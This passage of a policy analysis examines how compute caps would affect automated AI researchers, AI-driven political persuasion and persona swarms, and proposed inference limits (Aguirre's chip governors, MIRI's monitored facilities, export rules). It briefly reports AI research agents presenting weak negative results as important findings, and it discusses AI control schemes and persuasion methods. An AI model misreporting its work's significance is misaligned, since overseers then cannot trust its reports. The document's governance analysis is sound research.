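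A training cap would probably ease the bottleneck for developers with many chips. If nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, no experiment has to be larger than that to be realistic. A firm with 10,000 chips needs about two and a half weeks for a run of that size and can do about 20 a year. A firm with a million chips can divide them into 100 groups and do about 2,000 a year, all within the cap, if it uses the chips for nothing else. Without a cap, the larger firm would probably use much of its advantage to train a bigger model, and testing ideas for that model would take bigger experiments.

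### Dividing the chips

Automated researchers run on chips that could otherwise run their experiments. Dean assumes that in 2027 the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run its research workforce. AI 2027's figure of 300,000 copies is based on this share. Experiments use 14% of the company's compute early in the year and 35% at the end, up from 4% in 2024. The company doesn't use more than 6% for researchers because additional ones would lack the compute to test their ideas. These shares are a best guess, and Dean is more confident in the forecast of the total number of chips.

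A simple formula gives a different answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in labor alone raises progress about 13-fold, while a hundredfold increase in both labor and research compute (the compute used to test ideas) raises it a hundredfold. If AI did all the labor, the developer would make the fastest progress by giving 55% of its research chips to AI researchers and 45% to experiments. Dean's forecast for late 2027 gives AI researchers only about 15% of those chips, which makes sense if experiments are much harder to replace than the formula assumes.

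Developers' actual spending on running AI researchers would be good evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. They quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, this doesn't show how large the AI workforce is, since the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

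### Measuring the speedup

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. The share was 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures who led the work rather than how much faster the work went. Even if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

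METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at progress more directly, by comparing growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index before and after October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the later growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

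The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

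Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute speeds up progress too. Counting it separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli takes this as an argument for rules that restrict research compute.

The disagreement affects how Anthropic applies its safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI rather than extra compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that the company has probably crossed that threshold. This conclusion is less secure if Tadepalli is right about what caused the speedup.

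Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that research labor would have to be about five times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take far more, about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing.

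For now, the loop probably can't sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for that to happen. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, although they think the gain has been rising. Progress can still speed up, but it needs a growing supply of chips or people to keep accelerating.

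### How good AI researchers are

Automated researchers do best on problems with a measurable goal. Cunningham and colleagues report from developers' own tests that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues.

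Judging which research is worth doing seems to be harder. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, reached 60%, where guessing would get 50%. If experiments are the bottleneck, a model whose better judgment let it learn twice as much from each one would be worth about as much as doubling the number of chips for running them.

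In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

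The logs show that the agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small synthetic or hand-assembled data sets. They presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the papers, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

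Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Still, biased grading can't easily explain such poor use of time and money.

Models' research judgment seems to be improving. Anthropic tested Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

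### Copies, quality or experiments

At present, the quality of automated researchers probably matters most to a leading developer, followed by experiment compute and then the number of copies. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had money and time left over, and a thousand more copies with the same poor judgment would mostly have produced more weak papers for people to review. Leading developers could already run far more copies than their human researchers can direct and check.

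Experiment compute is a real constraint, as OpenAI's heavy spending on it in 2024 suggests. Researchers with better judgment get more out of each experiment, so judgment and experiment compute partly substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data how far this substitution goes.

The order could change quickly if models learn to decide which questions are worth pursuing and when to abandon an approach. Developers with equally good models would then compete on how many automated researchers and experiments they could run, which depends on their total stock of chips. A cap on individual training runs doesn't limit the number of researchers or experiments. It could delay the arrival of models with these skills by holding back model quality, but a developer whose automated researchers find better training methods can keep improving its models under the same cap.

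## Automated persuaders and whether compute limits them

An owner could also use its AI workers to persuade people. A leader who persuades enough voters doesn't have to replace the people who might refuse to cooperate. A shortage of chips would slow automated research much sooner than it would slow persuasion, because a conversation takes very few tokens.

If a model held one 10,000-token conversation with each of 200 million adults, about three quarters of those in the United States, it would use 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, so the conversations would have taken about two and a half hours of that output. The 10,000-token allowance is generous, because models in recent experiments typically wrote six replies of about 300 words each, or some 2,400 tokens in total, which leaves plenty for rereading the conversation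 before each reply.

Each chip in the 870,000-chip fleet processes about 57 million tokens a day. At that rate, a 90-day campaign would need the following numbers of chips.

| Conversations with each of 200 million adults | Total tokens | H100-equivalents in use for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One in the whole campaign | 2 trillion | 390 |
| One a week | 26 trillion | 5,000 |
| One a day | 180 trillion | 35,000 |

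Daily conversations would take 4% of the fleet. Even the firm with 10,000 chips could talk to everyone twice a week.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The average effect was 9.4 points.

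Model size had only a moderate effect on persuasion. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion, but the researchers found no reliable link among models that companies had tuned in their own ways. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, though the two are probably the same size. This gain is slightly larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from 100 times as much training compute. A training cap would therefore make models somewhat less persuasive, but developers could make up the difference through post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run.

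Tuning also helped a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which took about 7.5×10^23 FLOP to train, a thirteenth of the EU's threshold. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o's. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that very small, widely available models can match huge proprietary ones. But the small model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a scoring model built from GPT-4o picked the best. Writing 12 drafts with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much arithmetic as writing one with a 96-billion-parameter model, and scoring them takes more. Much of the gain came from run-time scaling with a large model's help, so it would be hard to reproduce on a laptop.

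Personalizing arguments with a person's opinions and demographic details added only 0.4 points on average, and no personalization method added more than 1. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect by 27% over a plain instruction to be persuasive, but it also made some models less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the instruction lowered the share from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to make models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up did no better.

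### AI against paid persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite debaters and professional canvassers who had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, researched the issues for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

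| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' lead came from their speed. They wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

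A rule that slowed each conversation could therefore take away much of AI's advantage, but a limit on an operator's total compute would not, because a 294-word reply is only about 400 tokens and takes little compute to generate.

When participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children, models also increased donations over a control group by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. But £1 is a very small sum, and opinions don't always predict actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated.

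Most of the effect on attitudes fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up on attitudes, after a median of 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The follow-up on donations found no lasting effect from either. An actor who wants the effect to last until people vote must either reach them shortly beforehand or keep talking to them, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

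Other comparisons are less favorable to AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found Claude models about as persuasive as videos and campaign ads made by people, based on 10,417 people across two experiments. In the first, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points with either method, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Chen's team told the models to listen and build rapport, as canvassers do, while the Oxford-led team later used the fact-heavy approach that had done best in its own tests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes much of the variation between studies to context.

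Experiments during real elections found smaller shifts. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* covers the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American presidential experiment had more than 2,000 participants and found a shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. This was about four times the usual effect of political ads. The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. But participants had agreed to the conversation and knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* notes.

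### Getting people to talk

Outside a paid study, few people agree to such a conversation. Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Ads costing $199.74 produced 55 conversations. A second campaign offered people $1 to take part, and of the 8,253 who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations.

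A conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68 including recruitment, and about 5 cents of that paid for inference. If a compute cap made inference ten times as expensive, the total would rise by 45 cents, or 12% to 19%. A campaign would notice the increase, but recruiting people would still cost far more than inference.

Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video ads. But they counted the chatbot's full experimental effect and only 1% of the ads' effect, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates of how much would survive in the real world. At the median estimate of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots would be seven to ten times as expensive.

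Political campaigns tried AI conversations on a larger scale in 2026, mostly by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. One firm told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. People's willingness to reply, rather than compute, limited the number of conversations. At 10,000 tokens each, 30,000 conversations come to 300 million tokens, which a single H100 could process in under a week.

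These figures don't measure how many votes changed, and field tests of older methods give reason for caution. In a randomized experiment with about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston, messages about election security failed to increase trust, although similar messages had done well in surveys, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports a small effect of campaign texts on turnout. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a planned randomized experiment to test AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 election.

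People's total attention is also limited. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. One a day for 90 days would take 21 hours of each person's time, and rival campaigns would compete for the same hours. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

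A persuader also needs a channel that people trust. Platforms can demand verification, and people are less likely to trust a message from an unknown number. All the persuaders in the 2026 experiments were strangers to the participants, so the results may not hold against a friend or a family doctor. Personal data helps a campaign decide whom to contact, as in Houston, where a machine learning model picked out the skeptical voters. It seems to help much less in deciding what to say, but the personalization tests used only a few facts about each person. An assistant that someone has used for years could draw on far more.

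### Groups of AI personas

Automated persuaders can get around the shortage of willing listeners by joining conversations that people are already having. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of AI agents that pose as independent people online. They define a swarm as agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets posted the same text from many accounts, which made them fairly easy to detect.

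A swarm would sway people more by making an opinion look popular than by holding long discussions with them, since people often adjust their views to what others around them seem to think. It could also harass a journalist with thousands of messages that look spontaneous, or test many versions of a story and spread the one that works best.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) presents these harms as conditional. It cites some existing practices, including deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. But it finds that, although the components of fully autonomous swarms are emerging, nobody has yet shown that such swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes them from personas that human operators still direct, which are easier to build.

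Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, the best-studied earlier operation, had little measurable success. 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the cost and speed limits of such human-run operations, and that this campaign also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure. More output alone wouldn't widen the audience. A swarm of AI agents would have to enter new communities, which Schroeder and colleagues expect but haven't demonstrated.

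Compute would hardly restrict a swarm either. If each of 10,000 personas processed a million tokens a day, far more than a busy human user reads and writes, the swarm would need about 175 H100-equivalents. Its operator would have more trouble getting 10,000 convincing accounts and preventing others from linking them. Schroeder and colleagues propose remedies that target those needs: constant monitoring for coordinated behavior, stronger proof of who is behind an account, and rules that stop platforms and sellers from profiting from fake engagement.

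### One assistant or many fake accounts

A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience, which a swarm lacks. In 2025, ChatGPT sent roughly 4 billion messages a day to people who had started the conversations themselves, many of them daily users. The company doesn't need to advertise, create accounts or evade detection to reach them.

Suppose 50 million voters ask an assistant something political in the weeks before an election, and a slight slant in its answers changes the votes of 0.5% of them, or 250,000 people. A rival campaign texts all 200 million adults, gets 1% of them to talk and changes the votes of 5% of those, or 100,000 people. The campaign's rate of persuasion is ten times the assistant's, but the assistant has the larger effect as long as it changes the votes of more than one in 500 of the voters who ask. These numbers are guesses, but the example shows how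 a large audience can make up for weak persuasion.

David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 British experiments and the election studies, told reporters that models could meaningfully change people's minds if AI companies "put a thumb on the scale", according to Futurism. Hackenburg and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that a developer could tilt political contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

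Some actors already treat assistants as a way to reach the public. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes researchers checking how chatbots present candidates. In Georgia's Senate race, the chatbots often cited Jon Ossoff's campaign pages, which were detailed and clearly labeled. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of fake websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. If that works, the websites will influence people through the assistants.

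The case for the assistant is still incomplete. The experiments mostly tested models that argued openly for a position, and a subtle slant might persuade much less. A blatant slant would risk exposure by journalists, researchers or employees, and users can switch to a competitor. An assistant also can't easily make it seem that a person's neighbors have changed their minds, and a swarm of fake accounts could be better at this. No experiment has compared the two directly. A dominant assistant probably matters more than a large fleet of fake accounts for changing what people believe about candidates and policies, but the fake accounts could matter more for harassment or faking consensus.

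### What a compute cap would catch

A company can slant its assistant without using any extra compute. A slanted answer takes about as many tokens as a neutral one, so an inspector who counted operations would see no difference. A horizontal cap might help indirectly by splitting the audience among several assistants, but it would have to be strict. The 500,000 H100-equivalents suggested earlier as an example could process about 29 trillion tokens a day, 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI in October 2025.

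The cap would have to be even lower for a texting campaign or a swarm. A regulator would have to hold the operator below 390 chips to prevent even one conversation with each of 200 million adults over 90 days. That many chips supply only about 8,000 human-equivalent workers, so the same limit would rule out much ordinary business use.

Compute could matter more if persuasion came to involve long research and planning for each target. At a million tokens per person per day, targeting 200 million people would take about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A cap could prevent a campaign that large. But an operator could target 100,000 officials, journalists and undecided voters just as intensively with about 1,700 H100-equivalents.

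Rules about access to people would be more direct. California and North Dakota already require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a voter is talking to a bot, according to NPR. This may discourage some people from replying, but it probably won't protect those who do, because Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a person or an AI. Disclosure also doesn't address a slanted assistant, because its users already know it is an AI. For that, outsiders would have to test its political answers regularly, and the company would have to limit who can change them.

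## Caps that would cover inference, and what each would count

A compute cap strict enough to stop a persuasion campaign would also stop a lot of ordinary business. Caps suit AI labor better, because the number of AI workers a company can run rises with its stock of chips. How well such a cap works depends on what it counts. A regulator could limit the chips one actor uses, the speed of one AI system, the size of uninspected facilities, or the share of an AI fleet that works for its owner. It could also put a charge on tokens or reserve some computing capacity for the public.

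Four cases bring out the differences:

- A consumer service with a billion users runs on the 870,000 chips of the earlier example.
- The owner of that fleet takes all 18 million AI workers away from customers and puts them on its own project.
- 100,000 small businesses each run an open-weight model on eight chips of their own. Together they have about 17 million AI workers, nearly as many as the big fleet.
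- A firm finds a way to run its model with a tenth of the computation.

A cap meant to prevent concentrated power should restrict the owner's project but not the small businesses, and it should still work after the tenfold saving. It should also burden the billion users as little as possible.

### A limit on the chips one actor uses

The earlier example of a horizontal cap would bar any company from using more than 500,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's median estimates, all five leading developers were over that limit at the end of 2025. The cap would hold each of them to roughly 10 million AI workers, whether those workers served customers or the company itself. Its main advantage is that a regulator wouldn't need to know what the chips are doing.

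The design also avoids a side effect of training caps. A developer that can't use its chips for a bigger training run will probably use them for something else. If final training runs took up a quarter of OpenAI's compute and a strict training cap freed that whole quarter, the company could run about 9 million more AI workers. Under a limit on the whole stock, a developer at the limit can add inference only by giving up training or experiments.

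Users could lose a lot if the chips over the cap sat idle. The five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them and could keep at most 2.5 million. Idling the other 3.6 million would cut these companies' computing capacity by about 60% and raise prices. But other companies could take over those chips and run licensed models on them. Splitting up inference this way wastes little computing power, since a single rack of 72 chips can reach full efficiency with several hundred users. The extra staff, data centers and security would probably cost more than the wasted computing power.

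The limit has to apply to the chips a company uses, whether or not it owns them, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few. The chips of subsidiaries and partners that act together also have to count toward one limit. A government that exempted itself from the limit could end up with the largest AI workforce in the country.

Efficiency gains are a harder problem. After a tenfold gain, 500,000 chips do the work of about 100 million people. A regulator could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but if efficiency improves about ninefold a year, as estimated earlier, the limit would have to be below 700 chips after three years and would then cover many small firms. Efficiency gains would have less effect on a limit set as a share of the world's AI compute. If the gains spread to everyone, a company with 5% of the compute would still have about 5% of the AI labor. It would gain an advantage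 only from improvements it kept secret.

### Export rules that limited chips

The United States has tried limits on quantities of chips, though only for exports. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to limiting stocks of chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies could also apply for a general approval. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that one kind let a company build data centers around the world, while another came with a cumulative allocation of computing capacity.

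The rule measured capacity in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824. For some exports to a list of approved countries, the recipient had to promise not to pass the chips on to anyone outside the list, even by renting them out through the cloud. According to Hogan Lovells, shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, required sending this promise to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency, before export.

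An allocation in TPP restricts both training and inference. The specific warning to cloud companies in the *AI Diffusion Rule*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered only foreign customers who wanted to *train* a model subject to the controls. Nobody found out how well the allocations would work. Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month BIS announced it wouldn't enforce certain new requirements, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes, and the rule is now defunct.

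A cap that counted only arithmetic speed would badly underestimate the inference capacity of a fleet of Nvidia H20 chips. Earlier export controls limited a chip's arithmetic speed and its connections to other chips, both of which matter most for training. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within those limits, but gave it 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and faster access to that memory. Somala's *Ban the H20* points out that for some inference work the H20 can produce 20% more tokens per second than an H100. By one estimate, Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, and most of them probably went to China.

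Somala also argued that efficiency could make up for a shortage of chips. A country with a fifteenth of the hardware could still run twice as much inference if its models were 30 times as efficient. The 30-fold figure is doubtful, though. It seems to come from comparing two companies' model prices, and American companies can copy the methods that the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes.

In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, case by case instead of presuming denial (Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists AMD's MI325X as well). But one condition in the Federal Register (2026) limits quantity. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia ships 600,000 H200s to American customers, it can send at most 300,000 to China and Macau. This limit applies whatever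 the buyers do with the chips, and it would allow one Chinese company to receive all of them.

On November 16, 2026, BIS tightened its rules on renting computing capacity. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify the end users, and exporters need additional licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). The restrictions apply to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity (ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)).

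The stated aim is still to hinder training, according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running their models overseas (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If so, the rule will restrict inference less than training. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts expect a faster shift to domestic chips. Such a shift would weaken any limit that works through suppliers, because buyers could get chips elsewhere.

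### Aguirre's limits on total compute and speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has proposed hard limits that cover inference directly. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping the total compute that goes into any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the compute rate of a model's outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would have to report on models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, which could run some 20,000 AI workers.

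The definitions, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, start from a "compute causal graph". For a given output, this graph contains every computation that could have changed the output if its own result had been different. The graph runs back through the work of earlier models and stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Three quantities follow from it:

- *Training Compute* is all the computation in the graph of a neural network, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning.
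- *Output Compute* is all the computation in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed.
- *Inference Compute Rate* is the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between the two outputs.

This version of training compute is broader than the European Commission's in how it treats distillation. If a developer distills a large model into a small one, Aguirre adds the large model's training compute to the small one's total, while the Commission leaves it out.

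It is less clear how to measure the rate. In the earlier example, one conversation at 50 tokens per second takes about 1.5×10^13 FLOP/s, nearly seven million times less than the limit. If each conversation is a separate series of outputs, the service with a billion users is well within the rules. But Aguirre also says that for a model in steady use, the rate is roughly the total speed of the cluster running it. By that measure the service is over the limit, because its 870,000 chips perform about 1.7×10^20 operations per second in practice and are rated for ten times that.

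A regulator could use the causal graph to settle this. Copies that serve separate users don't affect each other's outputs, so they could be treated as separate systems. Copies that read each other's work on a shared project belong to the same graph and would count together. The limit would then allow the consumer service and restrict the owner's project, as a rule against concentration needs to do. The limit on total compute would restrict the project too. At 1.5×10^25 FLOP a day, a fleet working on one connected project reaches 10^27 FLOP in 67 days, or sooner if the model took a lot of compute to train.

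An owner could get around both limits, though. It could divide the project into parts that don't exchange results, or have its staff rewrite the plans every few weeks, because the count stops where a person makes a significant change. Someone who uses AI workers to gain power will be giving them new instructions anyway. Aguirre's main aim is to prevent a runaway process that ends in superintelligence. Regular human involvement makes such a process less likely, but it doesn't protect other people from whoever is giving the instructions.

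Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose another way to count compute per system, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. Ord's rule of thumb has nearly the same form. A cap on this score would stop a developer from using longer reasoning to make up for a training cap, but it wouldn't limit how many copies of a permitted system the developer could run.

Aguirre would enforce the limits through the chips themselves. Each chip could connect only to approved chips and do only a set amount of computation before needing renewed permission from a "governor", perhaps the chip's seller. The governor would see how much computation the chips did but not users' data or the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects limits on connections to weaken as developers get better at training across separate clusters, and recommends combining these limits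 with a running total of each user's compute.

These controls would themselves be a source of power, since a governor could switch off any large AI system by withholding permission. Aguirre concedes that within a country the scheme looks a lot like nationalizing computation, but considers it much safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. One suggested safeguard is to require several independent governors to sign each renewal.

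### MIRI's limit on unmonitored facilities

MIRI's proposed agreement, described earlier for its limits on training, would also require any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Because the rule includes memory, it would apply to a cluster of as few as 14 of Nvidia's H20s.

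Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A training run on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the size that requires approval, and two years to reach the size that the agreement bans. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. But 16 chips are already useful for inference, because they could run around 330 AI workers.

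The limit applies to what a company can do without monitoring, so a declared facility could still have a million chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, and keep running existing models. Inspectors could slow the chips or the connections between them to prevent training while allowing inference, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. But the draft sets no maximum on permitted inference.

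An owner could therefore put all 18 million AI workers on its own project, unless the project was prohibited AI research. The governing council could limit the world's yearly production of chips to prevent a country from stockpiling them and then leaving the agreement. That would slow the growth of AI labor overall, but it could protect companies that already have large fleets from new competitors.

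Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent a superintelligence that humans can't control, but they also expect a halt to reduce the concentration of power. A halt would probably make exclusive access less likely, because nobody could legally train a much better model. Like any training cap, it would do far less about singular loyalty.

The draft agreement's permissive treatment of inference made more sense when Scher and colleagues wrote it, because as of August 2025 existing models didn't seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. They wrote that once AI can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments must control inference too, which would take more invasive measures. If Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude now leads is even roughly right, the agreement already needs the inference controls that the draft leaves undeveloped.

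The agreement would also give governments more power over computing. Its council would begin with the United States and China, each with a veto, and might be able to disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such measures, but reply that on the current path, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a serious answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is weaker for today's models, because the agreement would give governments new powers over other people's chips without limiting their own use of AI labor.

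### A limit on internal use

A rule could address the owner's project more directly by limiting the share of a fleet that works for its owner. Suppose companies with more than 100,000 chips could use at most 20% of their inference fleet internally. The company with 870,000 chips could then direct about 3.7 million AI workers, and customers would direct the rest. Ordinary users would lose nothing. The small businesses use all of their chips for their own purposes, so they need the exemption that the size threshold gives them.

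The limit rises as the fleet grows, so if inference capacity grew 3.4-fold in a year, the company's internal workforce could reach about 12 million without breaking the rule. A fixed maximum would prevent this, but it would need the same efficiency adjustments as any other limit on chips.

Internal use is hard to define. If the rule covered research and training as well as inference, OpenAI's internal share would probably have been about 50% in 2025. If it covered only work done by finished models, a company could describe a large automated workforce as part of training its next model. Safety testing is also internal, and a strict limit could discourage it. Exempting safety work would help, but it would give companies a reason to label more of their research as safety work.

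Sales to outsiders can also hide concentrated control. An executive could set up a separate firm and sell it 5 million AI workers, or a government could buy as many for a single ministry. Both sales would count as external, although one person or a small group would direct all the work. A limit on how many AI workers any one customer or owner may direct would close this gap, but the regulator would have to find out who controls each customer.

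Current law sets no such number. The duties on internal use in California and New York, described earlier, concern only safety frameworks and risk summaries. Ansari cites an analysis finding that the EU's AI Act covers internally used AI systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in practice how its duties apply to inference. None of these laws limits how many copies of a model a company can run for itself. A modest first step would be to require the state summaries to include how many chips and tokens a company uses internally.

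### Charges and public allocations

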